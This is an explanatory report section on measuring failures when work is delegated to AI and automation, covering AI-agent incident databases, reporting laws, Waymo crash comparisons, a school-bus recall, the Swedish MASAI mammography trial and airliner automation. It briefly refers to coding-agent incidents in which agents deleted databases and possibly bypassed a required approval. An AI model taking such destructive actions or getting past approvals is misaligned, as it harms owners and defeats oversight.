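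The overlap between collections gives a rough idea of how much they miss. Wang and colleagues looked at 20 AIAAIC records and 16 from the AI Incident Database with "agent" in the title, and found only six incidents in both. If the two collections found incidents independently, the total number of such incidents would be about

20 × 16 / 6 ≈ 53

Together the two collections contain 30 of these incidents. Both rely on the press, so an incident in one is more likely to be in the other, which makes the estimate of 53 too low. The estimate is pushed up when an incident is in both collections but has "agent" in its title in only one. Neither collection would include a failure that a company noticed and fixed without telling anyone.

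Collections can also repeat journalists' mistakes. In a statement about outages on its shopping site, Amazon complained that other media had repeated claims about AI-written code after the Financial Times had corrected some of them. Amazon sells AI coding tools, so it has an interest in playing down such stories, but an editor who relies on the first reports may well record claims that later prove wrong.

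### Duties to report, and what records leave out

Laws that require companies to report failures could make the records less dependent on the press, but current laws cover few cases. In the European Union, companies whose general-purpose AI models pose a "systemic risk" have had to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office since August 2025. Article 73 of the EU's AI Act separately requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to report serious incidents. The deadline is normally 15 days, or ten if someone has died. The EU has postponed the main rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 at the earliest, so this requirement will have little effect before then.

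Since January 2026, California has required developers of the most powerful models to report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A New York law that takes effect in January 2027 will give developers 72 hours.

The Replit, PocketOS and Kiro cases would probably fall outside these duties. Coding agents are not on the EU's list of high-risk uses, and a deleted database that its owner recovers is unlikely to count as serious harm. In California, a developer's loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury. The state also keeps individual reports confidential and will publish anonymised summaries, which will limit what outside researchers can learn.

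The public collections also omit much of what researchers need. According to Wang and colleagues, neither repository records how autonomously a system was running, how many actions it took after the last human input, whether it had to pass a checkpoint, whether anyone could undo the result, or who was harmed. An entry with this information would show whether Kiro bypassed a required approval or nobody had required one. To calculate failure rates from such entries, researchers would also need companies to publish how many tasks their agents complete without trouble.

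## Outcome statistics: whether delegation reduces failures overall

Researchers test whether delegation makes failures rarer by dividing the number of failures by the *exposure*, the amount of use in which a failure could have happened, such as miles driven or patients screened. They then compare this rate with that of people doing the same work. The best figures come from driverless cars, breast screening and airliners, and most show a lower failure rate with delegation.

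### Waymo's cars and human drivers

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. Waymo estimates that its cars had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, a difference of 841 crashes. By the same estimate, they had 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or a death, about 3 instead of 58. The table shows injury crashes by type, regardless of who was at fault.

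| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Front to rear | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Between vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | −82% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Secondary crash | 55 | 23 | −59% |
| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | −82% |
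| Other | 20 | 3 | −85% |

Kusano and colleagues at Waymo published a peer-reviewed comparison in 2025, when the cars had driven 56.7 million miles. According to Waymo's summary, they found 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections, 92% fewer with pedestrians and 82% fewer with cyclists. These reductions have hardly changed since then, and the cars have now driven almost five times as far.

Deaths are still too rare to compare. Waymo's cars have driven nearly the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated would be needed, but that distance is enough only if nobody dies. The company does not publish a separate rate for fatal crashes, because it considers the distance too short for a meaningful comparison.

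### Choosing the human benchmark

Waymo counts crashes from the reports that US regulators require, which include very minor ones. For human drivers it relies on police records, which miss many crashes. It therefore assumes that 32% of human drivers' injury crashes go unreported, which raises the human rate to 3.77 per million miles, compared with 0.67 for its own cars. Without that correction, the human rate would be about 2.56, and Waymo's would still be 74% lower.

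Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) used a different method in *Rise of the machines*, a preprint supported by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research organisation funded by insurers. They read the description of every reported crash up to the end of 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police about it. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers in the same cities had 4.06 per million miles, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower.

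The two comparisons differ most in San Francisco, where Waymo puts the human rate of injury crashes at 6.71 per million miles and Teoh and colleagues put it at 1.27. The correction for unreported crashes explains a factor of about 1.5. Much of the rest probably comes from geography, since Waymo gives more weight to the parts of the city where its cars drive most, while Teoh and colleagues cover the whole urban area, including Oakland. Waymo's cars had 90% fewer injury crashes than human drivers by the company's method and 76% fewer by Teoh and colleagues' method, although the second figure is based on only five Waymo crashes.

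A driverless car also has no driver to injure, and 31 of the 64 cars that crashed were empty. This lowers the injury rate even if the driving is no better. Having fewer people on board cannot explain the whole difference in injuries, though, because airbags also inflate in empty cars, and Waymo reports 82% fewer crashes in which any vehicle's airbag inflated.

Some critics think human drivers set too low a standard. The transport news site Streetsblog USA (2026) said so in its headline about the IIHS result. The human average includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones. Teoh and colleagues accept this point and write that a lower crash rate than humans have does not by itself make a driverless car safe. Comparing the rates can still show whether replacing today's drivers reduces crashes. A comparison with sober, attentive drivers would require knowing how many miles they drive,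 which nobody records.

These objections make the size of the reduction uncertain, but none comes close to eliminating it. The figures cover only one company's driving in cities with little snow, and they exclude freeways. Other robotaxi companies publish little or nothing about their mileage, so researchers cannot calculate comparable rates for them.

### The crashes that remain

No type of crash in the table became more common, but the mix changed greatly. Front-to-rear collisions would make up about one in six of the human drivers' injury crashes but make up about half of Waymo's. In most of these collisions, the other vehicle probably hits the Waymo. Among the two-vehicle crashes of this type that Teoh and colleagues counted, the other vehicle hit the Waymo 13 times and the Waymo hit the other vehicle twice.

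A car that brakes hard for plastic bags would increase the first number. Teoh and colleagues instead found a rate 40% below that of human drivers, though the data are also compatible with no difference. If needless braking causes some of these crashes, better driving in other situations seems to make up for it.

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compares the mix of crash types, which doesn't require mileage data, so it could include every company that reports to the US regulator. A language model sorted descriptions of 828 crashes from 2021 to 2024 into the categories the government uses for human drivers. The share of crashes in which one car turned across another's path was less than half as large for driverless cars as for human drivers. The share of single-vehicle crashes was also much smaller. In sideswipes between vehicles facing the same way, the driverless car was stationary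 65% of the time, compared with 6% for human-driven cars.

The companies write the descriptions, and the model's crash type was correct only about three-quarters of the time where Jang could check it. Jang tested whether such errors could produce the two main findings. The finding about single-vehicle crashes became stronger after correction, while the one about turning is harder to confirm without relying on the model.

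### Dawn, dusk and turning

Abdel-Aty and Ding (2024), in *A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents*, reached a more mixed result. They matched each of 548 automated-car accidents in California with five accidents involving human-driven cars at the same or a similar location, on the same type of road, and controlled for the day of the week and the time of day. They measured how strongly each circumstance was associated with the automated-car accidents using an *odds ratio*, which is 1 if there is no association.

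Automated cars had lower odds of an accident than human-driven cars in rain (odds ratio 0.34), and lower odds of rear-end (0.46) and broadside (0.17) collisions. Their odds of an accident were higher when turning (1.99) and at dawn or dusk (5.25, 95% confidence interval 2.55 to 10.79). Abdel-Aty and Ding suggest that changing light may interfere with cameras, and that automated cars may not process complicated junctions well enough.

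In medicine, a case-control study compares people who have a disease with people who do not. In this study, both groups had accidents, so it cannot show whether human drivers or automated cars are more likely to have an accident over the same distance.

| Accidents | Human drivers | Automated cars |
|---|---|---|
| At dawn or dusk | 5 | 4 |
| At other times | 95 | 16 |

The odds ratio for dawn or dusk is (4/16) / (5/95) = 4.75, close to the published figure. But the automated cars had fewer accidents at dawn or dusk than the human drivers, although the reduction was smaller than at other times. Abdel-Aty and Ding write that automated accidents "occur more frequently" in these conditions, but their study design cannot establish this.

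There is also reason to doubt the dawn and dusk result. In the full data, which include cars with driver-assistance systems, 3.5% of the accidents involving automated cars happened at dawn or dusk, compared with 4.9% of those involving human-driven cars. The association appeared only in the statistical models. The matching also took account of the time of day, which removed much of the difference in light that the researchers wanted to study.

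Later work has not settled the matter. Jang's finding on turns seems to contradict the earlier one, but Jang points out that the two studies define turning differently and answer different questions. Teoh and colleagues count dawn and dusk as daylight, and Jang reports no separate result for those hours. The fivefold figure is therefore weak evidence that the cars are dangerous in low sun, though it is a good reason to test them in those conditions.

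### Passing stopped school buses

US drivers generally have to stop for a school bus flashing its red lights, because children may be crossing. In the autumn of 2025, Waymo's cars began stopping for these buses but driving on too early. Waymo described the fault to the US road safety regulator in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars are programmed to avoid blocking buses and other priority vehicles. After a software release in August changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do, some classified themselves as blocking the school bus and drove past it to clear the road.

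This was a fault in reasoning, and all 3,067 cars with the software had it. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations but no collisions, so a crash rate could not have revealed the problem. The company had updated every car by 17 November. When it announced the recall, it could truthfully say that its cars had a twelfth as many injury crashes with pedestrians as human drivers, as Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025) reports.

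The school district in Austin, Texas, used bus cameras to document 23 violations, and violations continued after the recall (Education Week, 2026). The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes one from 12 January 2026. A Waymo stopped for a bus and sent a remote worker in Michigan a query about whether it was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered no, and the car drove past while the bus was picking up children. The outcome was the same as in the autumn, but this time the remote worker made the error.

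Five other vehicles passed the same bus during that stop, so people make this mistake too. To compare the rates, someone would have to count how many stopped buses Waymos and human drivers each encountered. Waymo's safety board considered how often people pass school buses before it decided on the recall, but the company's filing gives no figures.

Long-run averages can also hide a fault in one version of the software. Waymo combines the miles from all its releases because splitting them would leave too few crashes in each group for a reliable comparison. A dangerous release used for two months would therefore have little effect on an average over several years.

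### How many miles it takes to see a rare crash double

Suppose human drivers have 4 crashes per million miles, of which 0.05 are of one rare type. Those are roughly the rates Teoh and colleagues found for all crashes and for crashes with cyclists. Suppose also that replacing the drivers with automated cars cuts total crashes by 80%, to 0.8 per million miles, but doubles the rare type to 0.1.

Over 200 million miles, total crashes fall from 800 to 160, but crashes of the rare type rise from 10 to 20. Nearly everyone would welcome the change, but engineers would also want to know about those ten extra crashes.

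A test of just 2 million miles would usually detect the fall in total crashes. Over that distance, human drivers would average 8 crashes and would have 3 or fewer only about 4% of the time. The automated cars would have 3 or fewer about 92% of the time.

Over 2 million miles, the expected number of rare crashes is 0.1 for human drivers and 0.2 for the automated cars, so the most likely count is zero for both. After 200 million miles, engineers could investigate if the automated cars had had 16 or more. A count that high would occur about 5% of the time if the cars had these crashes at the human rate (10 expected), and about 84% of the time if they had them at twice that rate (20 expected). Detecting the doubling takes about 100 times as many miles as detecting the fall in total crashes.

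For other rare crashes, the same standard requires enough miles to expect about ten at the human rate. If *r* is the human rate per mile, then

miles needed ≈ 10 / r

Human drivers in the IIHS comparison had about 0.022 fatal crashes per million miles, so detecting a doubling of that rate would take around 450 million miles of driving. For a type of crash that happens once in a billion miles, detecting a doubling would take 10 billion miles.

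A short record can establish little, as the data on cyclists show. In 50 million miles, Teoh and colleagues counted three crashes between a Waymo and a cyclist, when human drivers would have had about 2.5. Waymo's true rate could plausibly have been anywhere from 62% lower than the human rate to almost four times as high. Waymo's larger data set has 9 injury crashes with cyclists, when human drivers would have had 65. This makes an increase look very unlikely, though the data come from the company and cover only crashes with injuries.

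Engineers also have to know which type of crash to count. If they check 20 types, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, they should expect one false alarm even if nothing has become worse. Crashes of a type they have not thought of may be spread over several categories, so the rate of that type could double without anyone noticing. The total number of failures can therefore fall even if some failure modes have become more common or are new.

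### Breast screening in Sweden

Swedish researchers avoided the problem of choosing a benchmark by randomly assigning women to one of two kinds of screening. In their MASAI trial, half of about 106,000 women had standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram. For the other half, an AI system scored each mammogram, sent low-risk ones to one radiologist and high-risk ones to two, and marked suspicious areas. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results, and *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (ecancer, 2026) adds the numbers of cancers.

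| | With AI | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

*Interval cancers* are those diagnosed after a clear screening and before the next one, or within two years. They include cancers that the readers missed and cancers that grew later. The researchers had decided in advance to accept AI-supported screening if it led to at most 20% more interval cancers. AI-supported screening had 12% fewer, with a confidence interval from 35% fewer to 18% more, so it narrowly met the standard. Ecancer's statement that AI "reduces" these cancers by 12% is too strong, because the difference could be due to chance.

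AI also reduced the radiologists' reading work by 44%. The trial is therefore good evidence that a hospital can delegate part of this work without missing more cancers over two years. But the radiologists in the trial were moderately to highly experienced, so the result may not hold for later radiologists who have lost skill or never learned to read mammograms without AI.

Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer appeared between screenings. Some of the others would probably have caused harm later, and finding them early may save lives. Some might never have caused harm, in which case the women were treated unnecessarily. Determining how many there were of each kind will take longer follow-up.

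The new arrangement can also fail in a new way. If the AI gives a low score to a mammogram that shows cancer, only one radiologist reads it, and no colleague can catch the cancer if that radiologist misses it. The totals do not show how many of the 82 interval cancers were missed this way. To find out, doctors would have to review each woman's mammogram and score. The review would also show them where to improve the system, even though it already does at least as well as the old one.

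### Four generations of airliner

Aviation has the longest record of delegation. Airbus's yearly accident statistics divide jet airliners into four generations. The first two, from the 1950s and 1960s, had dials and simple autopilots. The third, from the 1980s, added screens and computers that manage the route. In the fourth, which began with the Airbus A320 in 1988, computers also stop pilots from flying outside safe limits. The earliest jets had a few fatal accidents per million flights, while the fourth generation has had roughly one per ten million.

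Automation explains only part of the difference. Engines, weather forecasts, pilot training and air traffic control improved over the same decades, and older aircraft often end up with airlines that have less money for maintenance. Airbus also has a commercial interest in the comparison, since it builds many of the fourth-generation aircraft.

Changes in the types of accident are more informative, because they match what engineers added. Crews of second-generation jets sometimes flew a working aircraft into a hillside they did not know was there. Such accidents became much rarer in the third generation, which had map displays and better warnings of the ground ahead. Loss-of-control accidents became much rarer in the fourth generation, as expected if the computers' limits work. Overruns and other departures from the runway declined less, so they now make up a larger share of accidents.

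New kinds of failure also appeared. In 2013 the crew of an Asiana Airlines Boeing 777 approached San Francisco too slowly because they believed the automatic throttle would maintain their speed. The throttle was in a mode that did not, and the aircraft hit a sea wall, killing three people. Pilots who set the throttle by hand can also fly too slowly, but not because they misunderstand the automation. The 737 MAX crashes were another new kind of failure, though flying overall was safer at the time than it had been for most of the jet age.

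### Tasks that nobody has counted

No comparable statistics exist for general-purpose AI agents. Even if companies published how many tasks their agents complete and how often the agents fail, a task would be a poor unit of exposure. A mile is the same length for a human driver and a driverless car, but one agent's task may be to answer an email and another's to rebuild a company's database. An agent could have a low failure rate mainly because its owner gives it easy work.

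Failures are also difficult to count in autonomous military systems, the IDA paper's main subject. Wars are rare and differ from one another, armed forces keep many failures secret, and an enemy changes tactics in response to the machines. Records from exercises would provide little evidence about failures that only an enemy would provoke.

Outcomes are easier to measure for narrower tasks. A company that hosts databases could count how many volumes people and agents each delete, and how often the owners ask for the data back. A hospital could randomly assign each cancelled clinic to a clerk or an agent for rebooking, then count the patients who don't get an appointment in time. If 1% of the clerks' patients miss out, 1,000 patients rebooked by the agent would usually be enough to detect a doubling of that rate, provided that the hospital already knows the clerks' rate well and the errors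 are independent. Detecting a doubling in a mistake that harms one patient in 100,000 would take a million patients.
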